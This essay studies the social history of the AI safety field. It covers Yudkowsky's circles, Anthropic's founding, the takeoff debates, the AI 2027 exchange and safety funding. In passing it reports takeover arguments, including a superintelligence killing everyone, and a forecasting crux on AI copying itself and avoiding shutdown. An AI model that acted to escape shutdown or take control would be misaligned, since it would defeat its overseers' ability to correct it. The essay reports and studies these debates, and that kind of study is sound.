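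The stages probably overlap more than the list implies. Oddly Influenced's *The trajectory of a collaborative circle* argues that Farrell's evidence doesn't support sharp divisions, and describes a gradual shift from talk to work and from criticism to creation.

### Roles and pairs

Farrell noticed that members of different circles ended up in similar informal roles. Bazille was a gatekeeper, someone who picks compatible people out of a larger crowd and introduces them. Monet was the charismatic leader, a novice who is a little more skilled than the rest and whose ambition sets the pace.

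Oddly Influenced's *Roles in collaborative circles, part 1* describes several roles that involve conflict. A lightning rod says in public what the others say in private, and takes the abuse for it. The novelist Émile Zola played this role in 1866, when he praised Manet, Monet and Pissarro in a series of newspaper articles, until the paper dropped the series and fired him. A scapegoat is a person on the edge of the group whose faults the members mock, often because they fear they share them. A peacemaker tries to stop quarrels from doing lasting damage.

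Other members, whom Farrell calls boundary markers, keep the group from agreeing too soon. Oddly Influenced's *Roles in a collaborative circle, part 2* gives an example from the Ultras. Antoinette Brown wanted to base the case for women's rights on the Bible, which respectable people would have found easier to accept, while Elizabeth Cady Stanton attacked the clergy and demanded the vote. The group took Brown's approach seriously but decided against it, and she remained a valued member.

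Members try out their riskiest ideas in pairs. At first, people in a circle show each other only finished work that they can defend. In 1925 Tolkien showed his mythological poetry to an old mentor, who advised him to drop it. He kept it secret until December 1929, when he and Lewis stayed up late talking about Norse gods. A few days later he gave Lewis an unfinished poem. Lewis praised it, then sent detailed criticisms disguised as footnotes by imaginary scholars, and Tolkien rewrote most of the lines Lewis had criticized. Tolkien later said his debt to Lewis was for "sheer encouragement", not influence in the usual sense.

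Lewis wrote that views he held timidly among unsympathetic people became indisputable again after ten minutes with his friends. Such reassurance helps unpopular ideas survive, bad ones as much as good ones.

Collins found that about 15 circles dominated European philosophy between 1600 and 1965. A circle typically had an organisational leader, who arranged its resources, and an intellectual leader, who came to stand for its doctrine. Marin Mersenne was the organiser for Descartes, as Bruno Bauer later was for Karl Marx, while Goethe filled both roles. Collins also pairs Fichte, as organiser, with Kant, but Kant publicly disowned Fichte's philosophy in 1799, so an organiser can have ideas of his own. Among the Impressionists, Monet set the artistic example, but De Strooper and Dekker think Gustave Caillebotte was the only painter who put time and resources into building a collective identity.

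### Six famous circles

All six of Farrell's circles became famous, which is partly why he had letters and memoirs to work from. Suppose 100 groups of ambitious young people meet every week to complain about their field, and five become famous. A historian who studies only those five will find that they all complained weekly, but will miss that the 95 that failed did too. In *Comment on Neil McLaughlin/1*, Bortolini (2008) agrees that failed circles matter but notes that they are, by definition, hard to find. Circles that did good work and never sought an audience are probably just as hard to find.

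Even a count of six cases may be too high. The podcast's host thought the book gave complete, orderly histories of only the Impressionists and the Fugitives, and was often unsure what had happened when in the other four groups.

The Impressionists were also a less clearly defined group than they seem. Fifty-seven artists took part in the eight exhibitions, and they presented only the 1877 show as Impressionist. Critics at the time also called the painters Independents or Intransigents. De Strooper and Dekker offer preliminary evidence that the collective identity became firmly established only decades later. Farrell could answer that the circle he describes did its creative work before 1874, and that De Strooper and Dekker studied what came afterwards. That is a fair defence of his account of 1869, but it makes the later stages look more like the history of a loose exhibiting society than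 of a group of friends.

Historians also disagree about how much the exhibitions achieved. Galenson (2024), in *Making Art Modern*, argues that modern art came to look radically different because of a change in the art market that Monet and a few friends began. De Strooper and Dekker think that the exhibitions mainly gave painters another way to reach buyers, and that the wider system changed fundamentally only later.

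As Bortolini notes, Farrell says little about money, even where a group had to pay for an exhibition or a journal. *A Refinement of Collaborative Circles Theory* (2013), a study of freestyle BMX riders in Greenville, North Carolina, also argues that the theory needs a better account of resources. This is a serious gap when applying the theory to AI researchers, who may need a great deal of computing power to test an idea.

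### From SL4 to LessWrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky found his early collaborators on mailing lists. In the late 1990s he argued about future technology on the Extropians list. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opened in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. In 2001 Yudkowsky started another list, SL4, for people who were no longer shocked by such talk about future technology.

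The organisation started before its vision was settled. By his own account, Yudkowsky began by believing that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it, and he took several years to give this up. Farrell's circles usually settle their vision before they go public, but the Ultras were still deciding what they wanted when they began holding public meetings.

Some of the roles are easy to recognise. Yudkowsky, who was self-taught and had no mentor in the field, was the charismatic leader. From 2006 he wrote on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson was a boundary marker, because in a long debate in 2008 he rejected Yudkowsky's argument that a single AI system might rapidly overtake the rest of the world. The group also had Collins's two leaders, at least from 2011 to 2015. Luke Muehlhauser, who came to the institute through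 LessWrong, ran it during those years, while Yudkowsky remained its best-known thinker.

The group was much less equal than Farrell's circles. Brennan notes in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* that the wider community came together around Yudkowsky's essays, the Sequences. Even in a pair, Yudkowsky could be the senior partner. In 2007 he described Marcello Herreshoff, with whom he had worked on AI theory for a year, as an apprentice. Collins's model of teacher and pupil fits that relationship better than Farrell's model of friends.

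Farrell's model fits a smaller group inside LessWrong fairly well. From about 2009, Wei Dai, Yudkowsky and several others worked on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, by posting rough proposals and criticising each other's. Most were volunteers with other jobs. One participant later became a research associate at the institute, hoping to do more of this mathematics. He found less of it than he wanted, was overwhelmed by emails about saving the world, and soon left.

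LessWrong's later history doesn't match separation or reunion. In 2009 Yudkowsky set out a plan for other people to develop the practice of rational thinking while he worked on alignment. *The Craft & The Community*, a post-mortem from nearly a decade later, complains that those people had neglected it. According to EA Forum's history of the site, activity on LessWrong had fallen to a fraction of its peak by 2015, then recovered after a full-time team relaunched it in late 2017. This recovery differs from the Impressionists' reunions, which were dinners among old friends and didn't revive their café or bring in new painters.

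### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Anthropic's founders were already well established when they left OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah had been joint lead authors on a 2016 paper that set out practical safety problems for AI researchers. Amodei then led research at OpenAI, where his sister Daniela ran safety and policy. Jared Kaplan, a physicist, and Sam McCandlish were joint lead authors on a 2020 paper showing that language models improve predictably as their size, training data and computing power increase.

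Amodei has said the group shared a belief that models would keep getting better with more computing power and that making them safe would take more than scale. Farrell expects this kind of agreement from a quest. The papers also suggest that some pairs worked productively together, though two people can be listed first on a paper without having traded half-formed ideas.

The rebellion is harder to match to Farrell's account. His rebels were mostly novices or outsiders with little to lose, while Anthropic's founders included senior managers who depended on their employer's computers for their research. They also broke with OpenAI after much of the creative work was done. Amodei has said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. He left at the end of 2020, and the group announced Anthropic in 2021.

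Founding a company counts as collective action, but a group that does so should then develop differently from a circle of friends. The Impressionists signed their own paintings and had their own reputations to protect, which De Strooper and Dekker argue is why few of them would promote a group name. They add that firms usually organise that sort of sustained effort. Company founders own shares in the business that carries the group's name, produce a joint product, and can hire managers to settle disputes that would have ended a circle of friends.

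Anthropic's founders may have stayed together because they still shared a vision, or because leaving had become expensive. Seven of them reminisced warmly in a conversation that the company published in late 2024, but a company has good reasons to publish a friendly account of its origins. Many new staff join for the pay or the research facilities, so the company's growth is not evidence that the original circle is still working. An observer should therefore follow the founders separately from the company.

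### How to place a group

A member or funder could look for the following signs. Each also has an innocent or less interesting explanation, so one sign alone is weak evidence.

| Sign | Likely stage | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Members agree on whom they oppose but can't name recent work they all admire | Rebellion | They mainly enjoy complaining |
| Members share unfinished drafts and argue about what counts as good work | Quest | A manager requires it |
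| New methods come from pairs, and the rest of the group adopts them | Creative work | Two people would have succeeded anyway |
| The group acquires a name, a budget and someone to run events | Collective action | A funder wanted an organisation to pay |
| Members quarrel over credit, admission or ties to rivals | Separation | The group has grown quickly |
| Managers assign work and members would lose money by leaving | Company | The founders may still work as a circle |

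A member's departure can be informative if the observer knows the reason. H. G. Wells left the Rye circle as its members settled on a vision he didn't share. Conrad wanted to describe a boat on the water with a vividness of its own, while Wells was content to call it a boat and continue the story. They disagreed about what novels are for, which suggests that the circle had a quest.

The stage also affects which kind of funding helps. Phillips, who managed arts grants, thought a good grant would support the whole circle, because awards to individuals might unbalance it. She also doubted that a selection committee could create a circle by putting strangers together for a short residency.

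People who look back on a group tend to remember the members who became famous. Henri Rouart, Armand Guillaumin and Charles Tillot each took part in at least six of the eight Impressionist exhibitions, and Paul Cézanne in only two, but most people now would name Cézanne as the Impressionist among the four. Memories of a break-up can be just as selective. The host of Oddly Influenced recognised his own former circle of software testers in Farrell's account, including the accusations of betrayal. He wanted to use the circle as a case study, but the other former members were uninterested, didn't reply or, he suspected, still thought badly of him, so the comparison relies on his version alone.

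Accounts of small groups can easily leave out the ones that went wrong. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups in the rationalist community that developed very strange beliefs. Someone who had read only about Monet's and Tolkien's groups would see intense meetings and a shared suspicion of outsiders as promising signs.

Hindsight can also make a later result look like the original plan. When OpenAI announced Amodei's departure in December 2020, it said that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Anthropic now sells AI models to businesses and the public, so someone judging by today's company could easily assume that its founders left OpenAI to do that.

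## Whether opposition between camps produces new ideas

Farrell's circles agreed on whom they opposed before they knew what they wanted. Collins similarly thinks that whole schools shape their rivals' positions, so when one school changes its argument, the others have to change theirs. If he is right, a funder who supported only the most promising alignment camp would also weaken that camp by removing the people it argues with.

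### What Heidegger gave Carnap

Collins calls Heidegger's existentialists and Carnap's logical positivists "perfect foils". Both men had studied with the Neo-Kantian philosopher Heinrich Rickert, so each knew the tradition the other was leaving. In a 1929 lecture, Heidegger said that "the nothing itself nothings". Carnap soon published an essay using this sentence to show that grammatical German can be meaningless, since "nothing" doesn't name a thing that could do something.

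But Carnap had already attacked metaphysical pseudo-problems in a book published in 1928, the year before Heidegger's lecture, so Heidegger gave him a memorable target but not the idea itself.

Opposition can sharpen arguments, because people have to define their terms and defend premises they used to take for granted. It can also lead to new concepts or methods that people go on using after the quarrel. Or it can harden positions, so that people repeat the same arguments with more confidence. Collins's claim about creativity depends on new concepts and methods, but the Carnap example mostly shows sharper arguments.

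### Three rounds of the takeoff debate

AI researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that one project's AI might improve its own design, use the better design to improve itself again, and overtake the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson also expected growth to speed up enormously, but across a whole economy of firms that trade with and copy each other, as happened after the inventions of farming and industry. He thought the most likely cause was emulations, copies of human brains running on computers.

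Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson changed his mind. But in 2013 Yudkowsky published a long paper that restated the dispute as a question about returns, meaning how much more capable an AI becomes for each unit of thought it spends on improving itself. People can try to measure that, so this is a fair example of a new concept that came out of opposition. Hanson's 2016 book on emulations, *The Age of Em*, is not an example, because he had already published the basic idea in 1994.

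Yudkowsky had a similar argument with Paul Christiano in late 2021. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy before it became powerful enough to take over. Yudkowsky thought a dangerous system could arrive before AI had changed the economy much. Christiano had defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this slow takeoff would require growth of about 19% a year for four years, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

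Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views on takeoff affected how hard they thought alignment would be. Christiano hoped researchers could practise on slightly weaker systems and get help from them. Yudkowsky expected methods that worked on weak systems to fail on the first truly dangerous one, and he thought nobody would get a second try.

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for predictions that would separate their views on AI takeoff and found few. The best known concerned whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be right should then have favoured Yudkowsky by about two to one. If every system had failed, the same person should have favoured Christiano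 by only about 1.1 to one (0.92 / 0.84). This was weak evidence to get after four years, and it came from a question about mathematics rather than takeoff.

Yudkowsky and Christiano published long lists of their reasons in 2022, which made it easier to see where they disagreed, but neither adopted the other's position. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that Christiano went on a podcast in November 2026 to warn that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year. This isn't a concession to Yudkowsky, because Christiano's slow takeoff view was always about how smooth progress would be, not when it would happen.

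The argument resumed in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, so a superintelligent system would end up with goals nobody chose and would kill everyone in pursuing them. They called for an international halt. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that imperfect alignment need not lead to catastrophe, and that gradual progress would give researchers time to learn from weaker systems. Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that the book did not defend the sudden leap in ability that its argument seemed to need. Defenders of the book replied that its argument did not depend on such a leap.

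That reply is useful because it makes clear to critics that disproving a sudden takeoff would not be enough. Apart from that, I would count this round mainly as hardening, since both sides mostly restated positions they had held for years, and neither the authors nor these two critics changed their conclusions.

### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

The most productive exchange was between two teams that published twelve days apart in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a detailed scenario in which companies automate AI research and reach superintelligence soon afterwards. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations could adapt.

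At first the teams talked past each other. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 team called its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic", because it expected AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they had barely mentioned self-improvement because it wasn't what they disagreed about. They argued that a system that redesigns itself still can't remove obstacles in the outside world. They declined to reply point by point because they expected that they too would talk past their critics. They said they had been more successful with moderated conversations, and had held eight to ten of them in a year.

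In July 2025, members of both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they published in *Asterisk* that November, lists 11 points of agreement. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, only faster and more cheaply. Both teams accepted that AI would be a fairly normal technology before strong AGI, and that the world would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within a decade. This narrowed their dispute to whether strong AGI would arrive soon.

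Narayanan and Kapoor's side has since moved towards its opponents' main question. In September 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began improving itself, though they admitted that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. By July 2026, Narayanan was writing in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through self-improvement. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new nonprofit, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They put measuring progress towards self-improvement first among its four research directions. They still expect slow-changing institutions to limit AI's effects.

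They also have a new method. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argued for testing AI on long, messy tasks as well as standard benchmarks, which they do through a project called CRUX. In one test, AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers rejected. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the researchers recorded their own predictions before running the tests. Opposition probably contributed to this work, because the two teams had promised in their joint statement to develop measures that would distinguish their predictions. But by then AI companies were openly trying to automate their own research, so self-improvement would have been hard to ignore anyway.

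The AI 2027 team has changed its forecasts repeatedly, mostly because of new data. Between April and November 2025, three of its members moved their median dates for strong AGI two to four years later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, citing new models and faster growth in the length of tasks they can complete. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI.

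That forecast is in tension with the joint statement, in which both teams had agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though their agreement doesn't guarantee that they were right.

Collins would also expect somebody to reject both positions. STABL's founders now place themselves between people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from AI. Thirteen days after their announcement, the education writer Audrey Watters argued against the "normal" label itself in a talk she published as *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026).

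### When opponents have to work together

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree design a test together. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues present this as a remedy for disputes that would otherwise stay unresolved (*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). It suits questions that an experiment can answer soon. Bowes (2025), for example, reports two studies with 6,181 participants that tested rival theories of how political ideology affects people's willingness to update their beliefs in response to evidence.

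In 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to discuss whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. They ran the project for the Forecasting Research Institute and reported it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. For eight weeks the participants read, argued and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

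| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

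The gap in the main forecast shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates. The effect of debate was smaller than this, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the growing attention from policymakers and the public to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. In Field's survey, the least concerned experts knew the least about safety concepts, and 63% of all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek similar things, such as resources. Field suggests that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. This might help people who have never encountered the arguments, but the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues'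 project had encountered them and stayed sceptical.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow a typical disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The concerned group most wanted evidence about progress in alignment, while the sceptics most wanted evidence about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

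Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Collins might take this as a sign of loyalty to a school, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would infer their peers had seen important new evidence.

The project had only 22 participants, so it can't show how sceptics and worriers in general would behave. Open Philanthropy, whose staff helped find the concerned participants, paid for it. The collaboration persuaded hardly anyone, but it made the disagreement much clearer and produced a new way to score cruxes. A funder who judged it only by how far opinions converged would miss most of its value.

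Past accuracy hasn't resolved the dispute either. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from an earlier project, all of which had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both underestimated AI progress.

### Why some disputes turn bitter

Collins traces much intellectual bitterness to people who almost won a place at the centre of attention. Marx wrote in obscurity for decades and saved his harshest attacks for Bakunin and other revolutionaries who had the prominence he wanted. On this view, the worst quarrels should be between thinkers with similar views.

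Newcomers from another field can cause a different kind of bitterness. Insiders think the newcomers have missed the important questions, and the newcomers may think the insiders are out of date. After helping to discover the structure of DNA, James Watson tried to remake Harvard's biology department around molecular biology. Collins says the traditional field biologists responded by creating the new subdiscipline of ecology. Ecology was much older, so at most they gave it a new form, but the example still shows that a hostile dispute can produce new ideas.

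Separate funding makes it easier for rival camps to stay hostile, as it did for the scholars of Baghdad. Collins thinks hostility is worst when politics is involved, because one side may be able to win by force. The caliph's officials imprisoned and threatened Ibn Hanbal, a leading teacher of hadith, but he refused to accept the official theology. The caliphate eventually gave in, and his followers gained intellectual as well as religious prestige. By the eleventh century, mobs were driving even moderate rationalists out of teaching in Baghdad.

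### Safety and ethics

The dispute between AI safety and AI ethics has all four causes. Ethics researchers had won considerable public attention by 2020, but much of it shifted to extinction risk in 2023. That March, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored harms that AI companies were already causing. Each side also makes claims about the other's subject, and the two have separate conferences and funders.

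Politics raised the stakes of the dispute because both camps want governments to adopt their priorities. When the British government held a summit on AI safety in November 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals complained that it had left out the communities and workers most affected by AI.

The dispute has produced at least one new concept. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL" for a group of seven ideologies, including transhumanism and effective altruism. They argue that these ideologies drive the race to build general AI and descend partly from eugenics. Critics of AI companies still use the term. But it is a theory about opponents' motives, so the people it describes have little reason to continue the debate.

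A simpler explanation for the bitterness is that each side thinks the other's priorities will get people hurt. Collins's account also predicts that ethics and safety researchers who share an employer or funder will treat each other more politely than those who don't, even when they disagree just as much. Someone could test this by comparing how researchers with and without that tie write about each other.

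### When opposition is likely to help

Opponents should first find out what kind of disagreement they have. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, sorts premises into definitions, facts, causes and morals. The AI 2027 exchange improved once both teams had defined strong AGI, but a definition won't settle the moral question of whether present injustice matters more than future extinction.

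It also helps if opponents talk in person or on a call, ideally with a moderator, because each can ask what the other means before replying. Hubs that admit more than one camp make this easier. Opponents can be polite and still develop strong ideas. The Chinese philosophers Chuang Tzu and Hui Shih, for example, were friends who sharpened their positions by arguing with each other.

Each side also needs research of its own that the dispute can change. Yudkowsky turned a quarrel into a paper on returns, and Kapoor and colleagues turned one into a set of tests. People who only review a book, however, can easily go back to their old work. Coefficient Giving helps fund CRUX although it is the main funder of a rival camp, so opponents can share a funder and still disagree in public.

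Researchers in rival camps should write down their predictions before the evidence arrives, and choose questions that will have answers within a year or two. Each person should make their own predictions, since people who have to agree on a joint forecast may hide their doubts to protect their camp.

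## When camps split, merge or die, and what money has to do with it

Criticism from rivals seldom destroys a school. The medieval schools attacked one another for centuries and declined only when new patrons appeared. Collins thinks schools usually rise and fall as patronage changes, and he explains this with a two-step rule.

In the first step, political or economic change builds up or ruins the organisations that support intellectuals. For example, a government founds research universities, a religious order loses its land, or a market for books lets writers earn a living without a patron. In the second step, the schools adjust to the places available in the attention space. A school with growing support splits into rivals because it has more places to fill, while schools losing support combine because none can hold a place alone.

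Collins distinguishes his theory from the Marxist idea that thinkers express the interests of whoever pays them. He holds that money determines how many people can keep arguing, but that they develop their arguments in response to rivals. If he is right, donors who made their fortunes from AI could pay for a lot of alignment research without determining its conclusions.

### Three cases from the history of philosophy

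Collins's main example of growing support is the German university around 1800. Reformers raised the standing of the philosophy faculty and began to appoint professors for original research. The Idealists, who described the world as an unfolding of ideas or spirit, led the reform and benefited from it. They divided into followers of Kant, Fichte, Schelling, Schleiermacher and Hegel.

*The German University System and the Universal Emergence of Idealist Philosophy* (2013), a blog post on Collins's chapter about the German university reform, says that almost the same pattern appeared in every country that adopted the German system. That is stronger evidence than the German case alone, but the countries aren't independent trials, because the later Idealists had read the earlier ones.

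The order of events in Germany doesn't fit the rule well, because the Idealists split before many of the new posts existed. Karl Leonhard Reinhold was already teaching Kant's philosophy at Jena in 1787, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *German Idealism*. Fichte succeeded him in 1794, and in 1801 Hegel published a book on the difference between Fichte's system and Schelling's. The University of Berlin, which became the model for the reform, didn't open until 1810.

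But Germany had dozens of older universities under different rulers. When Fichte lost his post at Jena in 1799 after being accused of atheism, he could go to Prussia. Having many independent employers may explain the split better than having more posts.

Collins uses medieval India to show what happens to the losing side. The Buddhist monastic universities lost their political and economic support, and intellectual life moved to new Hindu religious orders. The victorious Hindus split repeatedly. Within Vedanta, for example, Shankara taught in about the eighth century that only one thing is ultimately real, while Madhva taught in the thirteenth that God, souls and matter are eternally distinct. Collins says the Buddhists meanwhile combined their old positions into a last synthesis, citing the philosopher Dharmakirti as an example.

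Dharmakirti is a poor example of synthesis during decline. He lived in the sixth or seventh century, some 500 years before the monastic university at Nalanda came to an end in about 1200. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes his theories of causation as largely original, so he did more than combine existing positions. Shantarakshita, who joined the two main schools of Mahayana Buddhism in the eighth century, is a clearer case of synthesis, but he too lived centuries before Nalanda's end. If a decline can last 500 years, almost any synthesis will fall within one.

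Schopenhauer's case shows the difference between money and attention, which the rule tends to conflate. He had inherited enough from his merchant father to live without a salary, so he could keep writing after he failed in Berlin, where he had chosen to lecture at the same hour as Hegel. The inheritance supported his work for 30 years but couldn't get him a place in the debate. When a place opened in the 1850s, he won it partly through essays that reached readers outside the universities.

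### How donors, companies and governments have paid for alignment

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a forum post updated in January 2025, collects most of the available figures up to 2023, including an estimate that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. For later years, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has published its own totals in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The table combines these figures with a few from elsewhere.

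| Date | Change in support | Amount | What happened to the camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Elon Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute | $10 million | More university researchers entered the field |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | $30 million | Work inside companies grew |
| 2021 | Two cryptocurrency gifts to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $19.6 million | The institute later turned to advocacy |
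| 2022 | FTX's charitable fund opened and closed | About $32 million | No visible merger |
| 2023 | Safety teams at four companies | About $32 million a year | Company teams grew |
| 2023 | British government taskforce | £100 million | Testing of models grew |
| 2024–26 | Coefficient Giving's expansion | $168 million, then $351 million, then over $1 billion | Its network grew but has not clearly split |
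| November 2026 | Anthropic's flotation | About $144 billion in shares for charity | Too early to tell |

The amounts aren't strictly comparable. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates Open Philanthropy's 2024 funding at $63.6 million, while the funder's own figure is $168 million. The funder's figure includes security and training, and *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that some of the funder's grants aren't public. The figure of over $1 billion for 2026 is a forecast, though Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone.

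Even so, support has grown. By its own figures, Coefficient Giving will have increased its spending on AI safety about sixfold in two years. Its 2026 budget for AI safety would then be about as large as its 2025 budget for all causes, which its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts at just over $1 billion.

### Growth and division inside the companies

OpenAI is the best example of a well-supported group splitting. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in 2019, the year before Anthropic's founders left. Both companies then found investors and recruits, so there was room for two. Collins would expect such a split, although the founders' disagreement with OpenAI's leaders alone would explain why they left.

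More money also leads people to found organisations that share a position. Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center both started in 2021 and drew on the network around Open Philanthropy. Counting organisations would suggest that camps were splitting rapidly, but the five tests for a camp would place these two in the same one.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated the size of the safety teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a smaller company, in 2023. Its ranges add up to between 25 and 95 people. It assumed each person cost about twice their salary and estimated the total cost at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Anthropic then had 164 employees. It now has 5,300, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), though most of them don't work on safety.

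A salary can also keep a disagreement from becoming a public split. *What just happened?*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, says that Christiano, as the writer understands it, privately opposed part of OpenAI's reasoning for building stronger language models. The writer could find no public criticism of the company by Christiano from his time there. The essay accepts that staying silent about an employer is normal. But because of this silence, growth in company jobs could increase the number of people who disagree while reducing the number of visible camps.

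The essay also argues that company work stretched the meaning of "alignment". Its example is WebGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that could search the internet. One of WebGPT's developers presented it as alignment work because a model that can look things up might be more honest. If the essay is right, money affected the content of the research as well as the number of researchers, which is closer to the Marxist view than to Collins's.

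### The collapse of FTX

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, set up its charitable fund in February 2022. By August the fund had given about $32 million to AI safety projects, including $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November. Its collapse is a useful test of the rule because the money disappeared for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research.

Collins would expect the camps that lost funding to combine, but none visibly did. This may be because his rule requires a lasting loss, and this one lasted only months. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund spent about $30 million on AI safety in 2023, nearly as much as FTX's fund had given. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* lists several new grantmakers and says that four of them planned to give between $8.5 million and $9.7 million that year, though it was unclear how much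 of this was new money.

After the collapse, many recipients had to return donations made after 11 August 2022. Someone could still compare projects funded shortly before that date with projects funded shortly afterwards, which would help show what losing a grant does to a line of research. There were probably too few grants for a precise answer.

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had also led a $580 million investment in Anthropic in April 2022. Anthropic kept the money, and FTX's bankruptcy estate later sold the shares to other investors. FTX's collapse therefore hurt charities that relied on grants but largely spared Anthropic, which widened the gap between grant funding and investment.

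### Government institutes

Government money could in principle support a camp that private donors dislike. In April 2023, Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute that November. In the United States, the National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy.

The British institute has mainly strengthened the testing of models, a research agenda that several camps share. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This political decision closed off a possible source of support for AI ethics researchers' work on bias, which is the first step of Collins's rule on a small scale. It didn't push those researchers into an alliance with safety researchers, as the second step would suggest,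 but they still had universities and their own conferences.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute turns to advocacy

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $500,000 and gave Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley about ten times as much. In 2017 it gave the institute $3.75 million, several university groups almost $10 million and OpenAI $30 million. The institute had been warning about advanced AI for longer than any of the others, yet it received less than a tenth of the money. An Open Philanthropy staff member explained that the institute's theoretical work had won little support among AI researchers.

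Judging by the dates, the institute did not give up theory because it ran out of money. Its leaders wrote in late 2020 that the main research programme they had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the institute $4 million, and an anonymous donor gave $15.6 million. In January 2024 the institute announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, and its agent foundations researchers left later that year.

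The institute turned away from research after receiving some of the largest gifts in its history. Its leaders said AI was advancing much faster than alignment theory, so research was very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments slowed AI down. This judgement about the evidence explains the change better than money does.

Donors outside the network around Coefficient Giving had made the institute less dependent on a funder that didn't share its strategy. It could then campaign for an international halt, which is consistent with Collins's view of independent money.

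The theorists and the campaigners still share a view of the danger, so they remained one camp after they parted, but with more campaigners and fewer places for theorists. Collins's rule covers positions that split, combine or die out, but not a camp whose members mostly keep their beliefs and change their occupation.

### Theory, interpretability and evidence of merit

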